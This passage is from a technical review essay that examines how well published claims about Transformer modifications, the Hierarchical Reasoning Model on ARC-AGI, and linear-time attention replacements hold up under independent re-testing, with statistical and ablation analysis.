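| HybridNorm | Normalizes after the feed-forward part instead of before it | +0.67 | Training failed |
| QK-Norm | Normalizes the vectors that determine attention scores | +0.53 | +1.39 |
| Sandwich Norm | Normalizes both before and after each part | +0.51 | +0.99 |
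| ReLU² | Squares positive values in an ungated feed-forward part | +0.49 | +0.93 |
| Selective attention | Uses some attention heads to hide tokens from others | +0.45 | +1.07 |
| QK-Norm with GeGLU | Combines the two changes | +0.34 | +1.69 |
| Selective attention with QK-Norm | Combines the two changes | +0.23 | +1.18 |
| Hyper-connections | Adds a second residual path | −2.03 | Training failed |
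| Attention residuals | Replaces the residual path with a weighted mix of earlier layers | −6.11 | −6.67 |
| SSMax | Makes attention sharper as the text gets longer | −6.21 | Training failed |
| Sigmoid attention | Weighs each token independently of the others | −16.12 | −18.03 |

### Softpick's 4.47 standard deviations

For each modification, Zhao and colleagues computed

z = (x − μ)/σ,

where x is its average accuracy, and μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the three baseline runs. For Softpick this gives (0.4922 − 0.4829)/0.00208 = 4.47. If a modification makes no difference and scores follow a normal distribution with this mean and spread, z will be above 2 or below −2 about 5% of the time.

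In 19 independent tests of modifications with no real effect, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95^19, or 62%. The team therefore applied the Bonferroni correction, which here requires a z of about 3, or a gain of 0.63 points. Only Softpick and HybridNorm passed. Five of the six declines also remained significant, four of them by margins so large that any reasonable test would give the same result.

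The gains are less certain than these figures suggest, because the calculation treats σ as known when it was estimated from only three runs. A t-test, which allows for that uncertainty, gives HybridNorm's single run a p-value of about 0.11 before any correction for multiple tests. This means a modification with no effect would differ from the baseline by at least this much, in either direction, about 11% of the time.

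Softpick has better support, because Zhao and colleagues ran it three times. They compared those runs with the three baseline runs and report a p-value of 0.0053. They argue that this test needs no correction for the number of modifications, but they gave Softpick extra runs because it was the strongest modification of its type, so the number of candidates still matters. Multiplying the p-value by 19 gives 0.10, which is above the usual threshold of 0.05.

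That test also estimates the noise separately for each design, again from three runs. If the noise is the same for the baseline, QK-Norm and Softpick, one estimate can use all nine runs, and Softpick's p-value drops to about 0.0006, or 0.01 after correction. The two extra Softpick runs averaged 49.18%, close to the first run's 49.22%. If the first score had been high by luck, the repeats would normally have scored lower, so the gain is probably real.

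The Bonferroni correction suits a reader who wants to avoid even one false discovery, but it misses many real gains. With a single run and this much noise, a modification that truly adds half a point would pass only about a quarter of the time. The correction also doesn't estimate how many of the 19 modifications helped. If none did, we would expect fewer than one to exceed the baseline by two standard deviations, but six did. The Benjamini-Hochberg procedure, which limits the expected share of false positives among the results declared significant, keeps five of those six gains.

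However, all six gains depend on the same baseline average, which has a standard error of 0.12 points. If the true average is 0.12 points higher, only Softpick and HybridNorm remain more than two standard deviations ahead. The noise floor may also be too low, because changing the seed may not have changed the order of the training data. Zhao and colleagues say in one place that it did and in another that the order stayed fixed. A few of the smaller gains are plausibly real, but the data are not enough to tell which.

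### How sigmoid attention lost 16 points

Sigmoid attention is the softmax replacement mentioned earlier, whose loss was close to the baseline's (2.547 against 2.489) despite the largest drop in accuracy. It differs from ordinary attention mainly in how it turns scores into weights. For each token, attention computes a score s_j for every earlier token j, which softmax converts into a weight,

a_j = exp(s_j) / Σ_k exp(s_k).

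If one score is far above the rest, that token gets almost all the weight. Zhao and colleagues replaced this with

a_j = sigmoid(s_j + b)/n,

where b is a learned number that starts at zero, n is the length of the text, and the sigmoid function turns any number into one between 0 and 1. In their experiments n was 1,024, so no token could receive a weight above about 0.001. When the model needs one particular earlier word, this attention returns that word's information at a thousandth of its strength. Softmax returns it at nearly full strength. The model can partly compensate by making the information itself larger, but then attention that draws on many words at once becomes much too strong.

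The clearest damage was on LAMBADA, a test where the model must supply the last word of a passage, often a word that appeared earlier in it. Accuracy fell from 42% to almost zero. Such a failure can have little effect on average loss because most tokens are predictable without an exact lookup. If one token in a hundred needs a lookup and the loss on those tokens rises by 5.8, the average loss rises by only 0.058, the increase the team observed.

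LAMBADA cannot explain the whole drop, however. Zhao and colleagues write that each of the other eleven tasks lost 3 to 8 points, which would make the average drop at most (42 + 11 × 8)/12 = 10.8 points. For the average to reach 16, the other tasks would have to lose about 14 points each, so either the per-task figures or the average must be wrong.

The inventors, Ramapuram, Danieli and colleagues (2024), had reported a very different outcome in *Theory, Analysis, and Best Practices for Sigmoid Self-Attention*. They used sigmoid(s_j + b) without dividing by n and set b to about −log n, which makes typical weights small at the start of training but still lets a token with a high enough score get a weight close to 1. At 7 billion parameters, the largest size they trained at Apple, sigmoid attention averaged 59.6% across their tests and softmax averaged 59.0%. On LAMBADA, sigmoid scored 66.5%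 and softmax 67.2%.

Ramapuram and colleagues had also warned that versions that divide by a power of n underperform without a suitable b and another stabilizing component. For longer texts, they needed an extra normalization step after attention. The Tencent result shows that one version of sigmoid attention fails badly, and that loss alone would not have revealed the failure. It does not refute the claim that a carefully adjusted version can match softmax. The inventors mainly claimed a match, along with faster computation, so a tie on the twelve tasks would have supported them.

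### Softpick and SSMax differ from their originals

Softpick's result has a similar problem. Zuhri, Fuadi and Aji (2025), in *Softpick*, defined the function as

ReLU(exp(s_j) − 1) / Σ_k |exp(s_k) − 1|,

where ReLU sets negative numbers to zero. A token therefore gets no weight if its score is zero or below. Zhao and colleagues instead computed the ordinary softmax weights, subtracted the average weight 1/n from each, and set negative results to zero. These are different functions, and the Tencent team's success is evidence for its own version.

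The inventors, Zuhri and colleagues, found that their version roughly matched softmax at 340 million parameters but did worse on all their accuracy tests at 1.8 billion, with the same settings as softmax. Its LAMBADA accuracy at the larger size, for example, was 43.5%, compared with 49.4% for softmax. At the end of training, about a fifth of the larger model's attention heads (the parallel units that make up attention) were producing almost no output. Zhao and colleagues overlook the 1.8-billion-parameter results when they write that the original paper covered models only up to 340 million parameters. Zuhri and colleagues were also less concerned with accuracy than with stopping attention from piling up on an irrelevant first token and avoiding extreme internal values, which make a model harder to compress.

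The re-test of SSMax may contain an error. SSMax multiplies attention scores by s · log n, where s is a learned number. Zhao and colleagues say it starts close to the baseline because 1/(s · log n) is about 0.12 and the baseline's scaling factor is 0.125. But the baseline multiplies its scores by 0.125, while SSMax, as they describe it, divides them by 0.12. If the code matches the description, attention started at least eight times sharper than in the baseline, which could have contributed to the poor accuracy and the failed training at 3 billion parameters.

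The team also simplified hyper-connections, whose inventors report gains in far larger models. Mass re-tests need such simplifications because every design has to fit into one program. A review by the inventors, like the one Narang and colleagues arranged, could have caught the differences before they affected the results.

### Seven wins over one baseline run

Zhao and colleagues trained the baseline and twelve modifications at 3 billion parameters. HybridNorm, which had passed the Bonferroni correction at the smaller size, broke down with all three seeds between steps 2,800 and 3,500, soon after the learning rate peaked. The team attributes this to a known weakness of normalizing after a part of the network instead of before it, which lets variation in the model's internal values grow with depth. They acknowledge that a lower learning rate might have prevented the failure.

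Of the twelve modifications tested at this size, seven beat the baseline, by 0.93 to 1.69 points, two did worse and three failed to train. The seven were all the promising modifications that finished training. Two of them had been within the noise at 1.2 billion parameters, and one of those two, QK-Norm with GeGLU, now came first. These results do not fit easily with the headline claim that most modifications do not transfer, though the team had chosen most of the twelve because they looked promising.

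These gains are all relative to a single baseline run. If none of the seven modifications made any difference, the eight runs would be draws from the same distribution, and the baseline would have a one-in-eight chance of coming last. Seven wins are thus much weaker evidence than seven independent successes, which would have a 1 in 128 probability of occurring by chance.

The size of the gap is more persuasive. The seven modified models scored between 50.83% and 51.58%, and the baseline scored 49.89%. The gap between the baseline and the lowest of the seven is more than four times the noise measured at 1.2 billion parameters. Bad luck alone is unlikely to explain this unless larger models are much noisier. Still, the average gain of the seven grew from 0.5 to 1.2 points between the two sizes, and a low baseline score would inflate all seven gains. Two more baseline runs, each taking about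 three days on two machines, would largely settle whether the baseline score was unusually low.

The ranking of the seven modifications also changed between sizes. Zhao and colleagues report a rank correlation of −0.27, but the scores they list give −0.43. With only seven modifications, neither figure is statistically different from zero. They conclude that the smaller test can show whether a modification helps but not which one will help most. Even the claim that it can show whether a modification helps may be too strong, because they did not retrain the other five modifications that had been within the noise.

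### Whether one recipe is fair

Both re-tests trained every design with the same recipe. Narang and colleagues argued that a useful improvement should not depend heavily on its settings. They added that if settings were the main problem, at least a few designs should have happened to work well with the shared ones, yet very few improved. Zhao and colleagues argued that tuning each design separately would bring back the unequal effort that the re-test was meant to remove.

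Researchers who compare training datasets face the same choice. *Open-sci-ref* used one recipe for all its datasets, because tuning each separately would mix differences in data quality with differences in tuning effort. Its developers (*Open-sci-ref-0.02*, 2025) acknowledge that they chose the recipe using two of the datasets and that it may suit those two best.

The same bias affects architectures. Standard recipes were developed over years of work on standard Transformers, so they are unlikely to suit a new design equally well. The optimizer tests by Wen and colleagues showed how unfair a comparison can be when settings are carried over from one method to another. LayerScale, which multiplies each part's output by a learned factor that starts at 0.0001, may be an example. It scored 0.9 points below the Tencent baseline, and Zhao and colleagues suggest that parts whose outputs started so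 small may have learned too slowly under the common recipe. LayerScale's inventors had adjusted their settings to suit it.

A fixed recipe can also be unfair to the baseline. Ramapuram and colleagues found that QK-Norm makes language models much less sensitive to the learning rate. If the shared rate is somewhat wrong for the baseline, a design with QK-Norm will lose less performance and appear better, even if the two would tie at their best settings. The Tencent team used the same learning rate at both sizes, and the three best designs at 3 billion parameters all included QK-Norm. Testing a few learning rates for the baseline would show whether this explains their lead.

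*Physics of Language Models* instead tuned every model, not just the new one. It searched a wide range of learning rates for each design, then trained full models at the best two or three. This also shows whether a result survives a second run, although it does not measure the effect of the seed separately. For the Tencent study at 1.2 billion parameters, training each of the 20 designs at three learning rates would have taken 60 runs, or about 40 days on one machine with eight accelerators. The team did about 26 runs.

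Engineers can use a fixed recipe to learn what will happen if they add a modification to an existing system and change nothing else, which is often what they want to know. But it is a poor test of how good a design can be, so a small loss under the baseline's recipe is weak evidence against the design. The settings would have to be very badly wrong to explain a large loss, such as the 6-point drop for attention residuals.

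### What a hand-picked sample can show

Zhao and colleagues chose modifications that had public code or a detailed description, and at least one published test on a model with 500 million parameters or more. To cover the same parts of the Transformer as the Google study, they added four modifications (Sandwich Norm, HybridNorm, ReLU² and gated attention) to categories that seemed underrepresented. Three of these four were among the six nominal improvements. Without the additions, 3 of 15 modifications (20%) would have nominally improved on the baseline, instead of 6 of 19 (32%).

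Some of the ties are also weak evidence about whether published gains survive. One modification limits extreme attention scores, but on the short texts used here the limit almost never applied, so the model was nearly identical to the baseline. GeGLU was compared with SwiGLU, which is very similar. Other designs are meant to provide benefits that the test could not detect, such as better handling of long texts, since no training text was longer than 1,024 tokens. Four of the 19 modifications include QK-Norm, so the 19 are not all separate ideas.

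For these reasons, neither re-test can estimate what share of all published modifications work. Both samples, though hand-picked, are still enough to refute the assumption that a published gain will usually carry over to another team's model without further adjustment. Changes to normalization did well in both re-tests, while replacing ordinary attention often lowered accuracy far more than it raised the loss. None of the four changes to residual connections helped at 1.2 billion parameters, though small dense models may be the wrong place to test them.

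## The Hierarchical Reasoning Model: the score held, the explanation did not

A mass re-test can run each design only once or twice. When a single design becomes famous, other researchers have reason to investigate which component produced the result. In June 2025 Guan Wang and colleagues at Sapient Intelligence, an AI company in Singapore, published *Hierarchical Reasoning Model* (2025). They described a network of 27 million parameters (HRM) that solved about 41% of the puzzles in ARC-AGI-1, a test on which much larger language models had done worse. They credited a design that imitates the brain, in which a slow module plans and a fast module works out details. Sapient Intelligence (2025) gave the same explanation in a press release that July.

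### The puzzles and the hidden sets

The AI researcher François Chollet published ARC-AGI-1 in 2019 to measure how well a system learns something new. Each task has a different rule for turning an input grid into an output grid, and each cell in a grid has one of ten colors. The solver has to work out the rule from a few example pairs, usually about three, and apply it to a new input, with two attempts allowed. Chollet, Knoop and colleagues report in *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) that two people who tried the original private tasks scored 97% and 98%.

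ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the benchmark, publishes some tasks and withholds others. HRM's 41% comes from the 400 public evaluation tasks, which anyone can download with their answers. Developers who use scores on public tasks to choose among versions of a model therefore risk the winner's curse. A hidden test set avoids this because developers never see its tasks. ARC Prize has a private set that never leaves its control and a semi-private set that it also uses to test commercial models through their makers' servers, so the semi-private tasks could leak over time.

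### How the model produces an answer

HRM keeps two internal states, a fast one, z_L, and a slow one, z_H. A separate four-layer Transformer updates each of them. If x is the encoded puzzle, the fast module computes

z_L ← f_L(z_L + z_H + x)

twice, and then the slow module computes

z_H ← f_H(z_L + z_H)

once. The model goes through this sequence twice and decodes an answer from z_H. One such pass applies a four-layer module six times, which amounts to 24 layers.

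An outer refinement loop repeats the whole pass up to 16 times, starting each pass from the states the previous one left. This gives an effective depth of up to 24 × 16 = 384 layers. During training, a program compares the answer with the correct one and adjusts the parameters after every pass. Tracing an error back through hundreds of layers would take a lot of memory, so the inventors traced it only through the last fast update and the last slow update of each pass. They justified this shortcut by assuming that the states settle at a fixed point, where further updates change nothing.

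After each pass, the network also estimates whether it is better to stop or continue. This halting signal saves training time because a puzzle leaves the loop once the estimate favors stopping. When computing the final scores, the released code runs all the passes regardless of the signal.

Two other parts of the system matter as much as these. One is augmentation, in which a program rotates, flips, recolors and shifts each task to produce up to 1,000 variants. At test time the model answers every variant of a task, the program reverses the transformation on each answer, and the two most common answers become the two attempts.

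The other is a learned code for each puzzle. A person taking the test sees the demonstrations and the new input together, but HRM receives only a single input grid and an identifier, which a table converts into 512 learned numbers. While training on the demonstrations, the model has to store any information about a puzzle's rule in those numbers and in its shared parameters. *Nested Shared-Operator Recursion on ARC-AGI-1* (Neri, Gaeta and colleagues, 2026) counts 448.7 million parameters in this table and 27.3 million in the network. At 512 numbers per code, the table holds about 876,000 codes, roughly one for each variant of the 960 tasks in the training data. The advertised 27 million parameters leave out the table, although the model uses only one of its codes at a time.

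### 32% on tasks the inventors had never seen

Posts about HRM on X drew over 4 million views, and this attention led ARC Prize to go beyond its usual check of the score. It published the results in August 2025 as *The Hidden Drivers of HRM's Performance on ARC-AGI*. HRM cannot attempt a puzzle without a learned code for it, so ARC Prize could not run an already trained model on the hidden tasks. Each test included training on the hidden tasks' demonstrations, so it checked the whole method rather than just one set of parameters.

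HRM scored 32% on 100 hidden ARC-AGI-1 tasks, 9 points below its public score. ARC Prize considers this drop to be on the high side of normal variation, and says that an overfitted model might have scored 10% or less. Some of the drop could be due to harder tasks, since nobody had matched the two sets for difficulty, and some could be chance. With 400 public and 100 hidden tasks of equal difficulty, the difference between the scores would have a standard error of about 5.3 points, so a gap of 9 or more would occur by chance about 9% of the time.

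On ARC-AGI-2, the harder successor to ARC-AGI-1, the model scored 2%, or two or three tasks out of 120, which ARC Prize did not regard as meaningful progress. The original paper had reported about 5% on public tasks.

HRM's score was remarkable for a small model with no pretraining, but much higher scores have since become common. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI*, a survey from March 2026, lists a combination of models at 94.5% on ARC-AGI-1 and 72.9% on ARC-AGI-2. It also lists a single language model, Claude Opus 4.6, at 93.0% on ARC-AGI-1 for $1.88 per task. HRM's hidden-set run cost $1.48 per task, including training.

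### Removing one component at a time

HRM's inventors had compared it with an eight-layer Transformer of the same size and found that HRM more than doubled the Transformer's ARC-AGI-1 score. They attributed the gain to "HRM's hierarchical framework" together with the loop and its halting signal. Their comparison changed the hierarchy and the loop at the same time, so it couldn't show how much either contributed.

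Their other argument was a resemblance to the brain. They measured how many directions each state's activity varied in, using the participation ratio,

PR = (Σ λᵢ)² / Σ λᵢ²,

where λᵢ is the variance along direction i. If activity varies equally in n directions, PR is n, and if one direction dominates, PR is close to 1. After training on Sudoku, PR was about 90 for the slow state and 30 for the fast one, a ratio of 3.0. The corresponding ratio in the mouse cortex is about 2.25. In an untrained copy of the network, both states had a PR of around 41. Training therefore made the two states different, but this doesn't tell us whether the difference helps to solve puzzles. The inventors acknowledged that the evidence was correlational and left the causal question to future work.

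ARC Prize changed one part of the system at a time and measured the public ARC-AGI-1 score.

| Change to the system | Result |
|---|---|
| Replace both modules with a plain Transformer of equal size, keeping the loop | Within about 5 points of HRM |
| Allow one refinement instead of none | 13 points higher |
| Allow eight passes instead of one | Score doubles |
| Train on the 400 evaluation tasks' demonstrations and no other tasks | 31% instead of 41% |
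| Make at most 300 variants per task instead of 1,000 | Almost as good |
| Make at most 30 variants per task | Within 4% of the best result |

The plain Transformer might have come even closer to HRM if it had been tuned separately. HRM also does more computation per pass, which could explain some of its remaining lead. With only one pass, the two designs tied. *Less is More* (Jolicoeur-Martineau, 2025) gives ARC Prize's figures more exactly. The hierarchy raised accuracy from 35.7% to 39.0%, while the outer loop raised it from 19% to 39%. On 400 tasks, scores near 40% each have a standard error of about 2.5 points, so luck could explain some or all of the hierarchy's 3.3-point gain, but it cannot plausibly explain the loop's 20-point gain.

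Ge, Liao and Poggio (2025), in *Hierarchical Reasoning Models*, reached the same conclusion with a different experiment. They removed the slow module and doubled the fast one to eight layers. The simplified model did as well as the original or slightly better, and its run took 1 hour 48 minutes instead of 4 hours 21 minutes.

These results are consistent with the 32% score on hidden tasks. That score came from the complete system, including its modules, loop, variants, votes and puzzle codes, and rerunning the system would have produced a similar score whichever part was responsible. When other people built pairs of systems that differed mainly in whether they had the hierarchy, most of the gain remained without it.

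The loop helps mainly during training. ARC Prize limited a model trained with up to 16 passes to one pass at test time, and it still scored over 15 points higher than a model trained with one. Ge and colleagues offer a possible reason by comparing HRM to diffusion models, which learn to recover a clean image from versions with different amounts of noise. In HRM, the states left by earlier passes correspond to the noisy images, so the network learns to complete answers from many starting points.

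### Why training on the test tasks' examples is not leakage

HRM trained on demonstrations from the same tasks it was later evaluated on. The training program used only the demonstration pairs and withheld the answers used for scoring, so this was not leakage. The benchmark provides these pairs so that a solver can learn the rule. A person studies them when taking the test, while HRM adjusts its parameters to fit them. The HRM paper describes this procedure.

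But it does change what the score means. HRM has to train again for each new set of puzzles, because it cannot use an identifier it has not seen. ARC Prize describes the method as using training to write a small program for each task into the model's parameters. A reader of an abstract about "universal computation and general-purpose reasoning systems" might instead expect a model that has learned to reason and can then tackle any new puzzle.

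Isaac Liao and Albert Gu had already used this approach in CompressARC, a 76,000-parameter network that trains from scratch on each puzzle alone. It solved 20% of ARC-AGI-1. ARC Prize guessed that HRM would do about as well if it also trained on one task at a time, but did not test this. In the 31% result, the model could still learn from the other 399 evaluation tasks, so it is uncertain how much of that score comes from each task's own examples. Leaving out the other 560 tasks lowered the score by 10 points, a quarter of the original. ARC Prize calls this a limited effect, though it is larger than the effect of the hierarchy.

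The inventors defended the puzzle codes to ARC Prize. They said earlier versions had taken the demonstrations as input, which worked well on larger collections of similar puzzles, but that learned codes did significantly better on the small ARC dataset. ARC Prize did not repeat that comparison.

### A smaller model with one network

Alexia Jolicoeur-Martineau of Samsung kept HRM's loop but not its brain analogy in her Tiny Recursive Model (TRM), which uses a single two-layer network for both updates. She interprets the slow state as the current draft of the answer and the fast state as working notes toward the next draft. With 7 million parameters, excluding the puzzle codes, TRM scored 45% on ARC-AGI-1 and 8% on ARC-AGI-2, compared with HRM's 40% and 5%. ARC Prize gave the paper its top award for 2025.

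Five points on 400 tasks are modest evidence on their own. The results are much clearer on Sudoku-Extreme, which has 1,000 very hard Sudoku puzzles for training and about 423,000 for testing.

| Model | Puzzles solved |
|---|---|
| HRM | 55.0% |
| TRM | 87.4% |
| TRM with separate networks for the two states | 82.4% |
| TRM with one state instead of two | 71.9% |
| TRM with errors traced through only the last two updates | 56.5% |

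Separate networks lowered accuracy by 5 points despite doubling the parameters. The largest loss came from restoring HRM's shortcut for tracing errors during training. Jolicoeur-Martineau points out that the shortcut treats HRM's states as settled after only a few updates, although the inventors' own plots show them still changing. TRM traces errors through a full sequence of updates, so its states don't need to have settled.

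The table also shows a benefit from keeping two states, since merging them lowered the score by 15.5 points. TRM does not have separate modules, but it retains some of the hierarchy because it still updates one state several times for each update of the other.

### What the votes and the passes contribute

In *Tiny Recursive Models on ARC-AGI-1* (December 2025), Roye-Azar, Vargas-Naranjo and colleagues tested the trained TRM that ARC Prize had released. They scored only the model's first choice, although the benchmark allows two. The model solved 40.00% of the public evaluation tasks with a vote over 1,000 variants of each puzzle, but 29.25% with a single pass over the original. More than a quarter of the score therefore came from running the same model many times. ARC Prize had found that using fewer votes did limited harm to HRM's score, so the first few votes may provide most of the benefit.

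The team also gave the model wrong puzzle codes, and accuracy fell to zero. This follows from the design, because the model can't infer which rule to apply from an input grid without demonstrations. Roye-Azar and colleagues write that the evaluation puzzles' codes did not occur in training, but that is hard to reconcile with their own result, since an untrained code would be no more useful than a random one, and random ones scored 0%. Neri and colleagues confirm that these codes are trained on the evaluation tasks' demonstrations.

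With voting, TRM scored 38.25% after one recursion step, which is 94% of its final score. This agrees with ARC Prize's finding that refinement matters more in training than at test time. So neither model seems to solve ARC-AGI puzzles through a long chain of internal reasoning.

Sudoku is different. *Are Your Reasoning Models Reasoning or Guessing?* (Ren and Liu, first posted January 2026) followed HRM through individual puzzles. In a single puzzle, the error usually stayed flat for many passes and then dropped to zero almost at once, or it never reached zero. Averaging over many puzzles hides these sudden drops, so the error falls smoothly from pass to pass and the improvement looks gradual. In some failures, the state settled at a fixed point that was not the solution.

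They also gave HRM nearly finished puzzles, with one row or even a single cell missing. It stayed at a correct solution only about 75% of the time and sometimes failed when just one cell was blank. The fixed-point assumption thus failed in the cases where it should have been easiest to satisfy. Ren and Liu attribute these failures to the training data, which contained only very hard puzzles. Adding partly solved copies eliminated the failures and raised accuracy on hard puzzles from 55.0% to 59.9%.

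They concluded that HRM guesses, and that it should improve with more guesses. Accuracy rose to 96.9% when they also let it attempt altered versions of each puzzle and combined several versions of the trained model. This is good evidence that a fresh start can free the model from a wrong answer. The evidence that it guesses is weaker, since a systematic search might also make no visible progress until it succeeds.

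### Whether two speeds help at all

HRM, TRM and later models differ in several ways at once, so comparing their published scores reveals little about the effect of any one feature. Shakhvalieva, Kharchev and colleagues therefore ran them through a common pipeline in *What Limits Recursive Reasoning Models* (September 2026). With equal numbers of parameters, shared modules did better than separate ones on mazes and ARC-AGI-1, slightly worse on Sudoku and the Game of Life simulation, and almost the same on arithmetic puzzles. The team concluded that an explicit hierarchy "is not needed". Its own model, with 13.6 million parameters, reached 59.5% on ARC-AGI-1 and 11.7% on ARC-AGI-2, mainly through changes that stabilize training.

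That model still has a fast state and a slow state, so the comparison tested only whether they need separate networks. In the same study, a control without recurrence scored 33.5% on ARC-AGI-1, far above the 19% that ARC Prize had measured with a single pass and not far below the 40.3% listed for HRM. How much the loop adds on ARC-AGI may therefore depend on how well the single-pass model is trained. The loop clearly matters on mazes, where HRM solved 71% and the control 8%. The Sudoku comparison is less certain, because the team says it retrained TRM on the full set of training puzzles but lists exactly the 87.4% that Jolicoeur-Martineau obtained with 1,000 puzzles.

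Models with a single state provide a more direct test. *Universal Reasoning Model* (2025) introduced a model that repeatedly applies a Transformer block to a single state, with a small added filter. Shakhvalieva and colleagues found that it scored 53.3% on ARC-AGI-1, well ahead of HRM and TRM.

In November 2026, Glass, Zhang and Swoboda (2026), in *Simpler Tiny Recursive Models*, found a way to make one state work on Sudoku as well. They first confirmed the problem. A plain single-state version solved more than 99% of its training puzzles but only 52.5% to 57.4% of new ones by the end of training, which means it had largely memorized. Their remedy was to update each part of the state at its own rate a,

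s ← (1 − a) · s + a · f(s + x),

leaving out a normalization step. Where a is 1, the newest result replaces the old value completely. Where a is 1/49, the state changes slowly and averages over many updates. The model decodes its answer only from the slower half. With the same data, parameters and compute, it beat their retuned TRM by 3.8 points on Sudoku-Extreme and tied with it on mazes.

Glass and colleagues suspect that HRM's slow state had helped for the same reason, by delaying information on its way to the answer and so making memorization harder. If they are right, the slow state was useful, but not because one module plans while the other handles details. They were testing their own method, and the idea still needs an independent check. Neri and colleagues made the opposite change, adding a third state at an intermediate speed. They found no consistent benefit, but with their small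 computing budget every version solved almost no puzzles, so the result is weak evidence for or against a third state.

Sapient Intelligence has kept the two-speed design. Three months after ARC Prize's analysis, Fortune (2025) reported that the founders believed HRM could surpass Transformers entirely. In May 2026 the company followed with *HRM-Text* (2026), which applies the architecture to language in a model with 1 billion parameters (*HRM-Text-1B* model card). Training traces errors back through the last two updates at first and the last five later, which moves away from the shortcut that had lowered TRM's Sudoku score by 31 points. The model also trains only on pairs of instructions and responses, and each token in an instruction can attend to the tokens both before and after it. Because so much changed at once, showing whether the two speeds help would require a comparison with a single-speed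 version that has the same data, compute and training objective.

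## Linear-time replacements for attention: from rival to component

Attention takes little compute on the small grid puzzles that made HRM famous, but far more when a language model processes a book or a large codebase. Researchers have long proposed linear-time models, which replace attention with a fixed-size memory, and several teams claimed that these matched or beat the Transformer. Those claims have held up on the standard benchmarks. But linear-time models turned out to be much worse than Transformers at looking up details in a text, and developers of large models now mostly combine them with attention.

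### From a growing cache to a fixed memory

Attention gets its scores by comparing the newest token's query vector q with the key vector k of every token so far. It then averages the tokens' value vectors v with the resulting softmax weights,

o_t = Σ_i exp(q_t · k_i / √d) · v_i / Σ_i exp(q_t · k_i / √d),

where i runs from 1 to t and d is the number of entries in a key. Token number t needs t comparisons, so a text of n tokens needs 1 + 2 + … + n = n(n + 1)/2. Going from 1,000 to 2,000 tokens raises the count from about 500,000 to about 2 million. The model also has to store every key and value, in what engineers call the KV cache.

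Linear attention replaces the exponential with a product φ(q_t) · φ(k_i), where φ is a function that transforms each vector separately. The query is then a common factor of the whole sum, so the model can add up the products of values and keys first and bring in the query afterwards. If q and k now stand for the transformed vectors, and we ignore the denominator, the layer becomes

S_t = S_{t−1} + v_t k_tᵀ,  o_t = S_t q_t.

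The layer's only memory of the text is the matrix S. This memory never grows, and each new token takes the same amount of work. *A Provable Expressiveness Hierarchy in Hybrid Linear-Full Attention* (2026) gives the memory's size as d² + d numbers, where the extra d are for the denominator.

Newer designs differ mainly in how they update S. Lightning Attention, in the form given in *Rethinking the Role of Efficient Attention in Hybrid Architectures* (2026), multiplies the old memory by a constant between 0 and 1 at every step, so that older tokens fade. Gated linear attention (GLA) computes the rate of fading from the current token, separately for each entry of the key. Mamba2 also computes from each token how much to forget and how much to write. Gated DeltaNet has a more elaborate rule,

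S_t = α_t S_{t−1} + β_t (v_t − α_t S_{t−1} k_t) k_tᵀ,

where α_t controls forgetting and β_t controls the strength of writing. The term in parentheses is the difference between the new value and what the memory already returns for that key, so the layer writes only a correction. If α_t and β_t are both 1 and the key has length 1, S_t k_t equals v_t exactly, which means the new value has replaced the old one. With the simple rule above, the memory would return the sum of the two.

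### Why exact recall has to suffer

Suppose the simple rule has stored n facts, each as a key of length 1 with its value. Asking for fact j means multiplying the memory by k_j, which gives

S k_j = v_j + Σ_{i≠j} (k_i · k_j) v_i.

The first term is the right answer, and the rest is interference from the other facts. The interference is guaranteed to be zero only if every other key is perpendicular to k_j, and a space with d dimensions can hold at most d mutually perpendicular keys. With 128 dimensions, the 129th fact must interfere with at least one of the others. If the keys point in random directions and the values are random vectors of similar size, the interference is about √((n − 1)/d) times as strong as the answer. For 500 facts and 128 dimensions, it is about twice as strong.

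Fading reduces the interference by erasing old facts. If the memory is multiplied by 0.99 at each token, less than 1% of a fact remains after 500 tokens. The delta rule prevents clashes between two values for the same key, but it doesn't increase the memory's capacity. No update rule can avoid the problem entirely, because a memory of b bits has at most 2^b states. If there are more possible texts than states, some different texts must leave the memory in the same state, and the model will give the same answers about them. Full attention avoids this because its cache grows with the text.

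We cannot use this argument to predict the length at which recall fails. Real models have many heads and layers and can learn to store only what is likely to matter. In the 8-billion-parameter linear models discussed next, each layer's memory holds about a million numbers, as many as a layer of the comparable Transformer caches for 512 tokens.

### The claims and a test with 64 training runs

Albert Gu and Tri Dao introduced Mamba in 2023. They reported that a Mamba model with 3 billion parameters outperformed Transformers of the same size and matched Transformers twice as large, while generating text about five times as fast. The papers that introduced Mamba2, GLA and Gated DeltaNet also reported results competitive with or better than the Transformer's.

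The most thorough test so far is Part 4.2 of *Physics of Language Models*, in which Zeyuan Allen-Zhu trained 64 models from scratch at Meta's research laboratory FAIR. The models have 1.3, 3 or 8 billion parameters, and each was trained on 1 to 2 trillion tokens of filtered and partly rewritten web text. Sixteen are Transformers, and the other 48 are versions of Mamba2, GLA and Gated DeltaNet. Allen-Zhu released the code and results by December 2025, but the manuscript explaining them did not appear until late 2026.

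Allen-Zhu took unusual care to compare the designs on equal terms. In a widely used code library, the default GLA has a memory of 256 numbers per unit of the model's width, Gated DeltaNet has 384, and Mamba2 has 512 for each pair of layers. The three also divide their parameters differently between the memory layers and the feed-forward parts. The results of earlier comparisons may therefore reflect these differences as well as the designs themselves. He gave all three the same memory, the same division of parameters and the same batches of data. He also shrank an output gate that could take up a third of the memory layer's parameters in GLA and Gated DeltaNet, and used the freed parameters elsewhere in the layer. He calls the resulting versions GLA5 and GDN2.

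The Transformer baseline was strong too. Its 8-billion-parameter version averaged about 62.6% on ten common tests, while Nvidia had reported 60.1% for a similar Transformer with the same data and token budget. One run of this size costs roughly $100,000, so Allen-Zhu varied the learning rate between runs instead of the seed.

Almost every linear-time model matched or beat the plain Transformer on the average of 13 standard benchmarks. At 8 billion parameters, the Transformer scored 66.9%, Mamba2 67.3%, GLA5 67.6% and GDN2 68.0%. These benchmarks mostly test knowledge and common sense, so a model can answer the questions from its parameters without searching a long text. The inventors' claim to match the Transformer held up on such tests in a large comparison by someone who had invented none of the three designs.

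### A birth year among unrelated text

To test recall directly, Allen-Zhu wrote five sentences that each gave a person's year of birth and spread them through unrelated Wikipedia text. He then asked models for the first person's birth year. Guessing among the five years would succeed 20% of the time. The table shows accuracy for the largest models.

| Tokens of unrelated text | Transformers, 8 billion parameters | Linear-time models, 8 billion parameters |
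|---|---|---|
| 0 | At least 99.1% | At least 99.1% |
| 500 | At least 99.5% | 94.9–98.2% |
| 2,000 | Above 97% | 68.2% at best |
| 4,000 | 94.6% for the better one | 50.2% at best |

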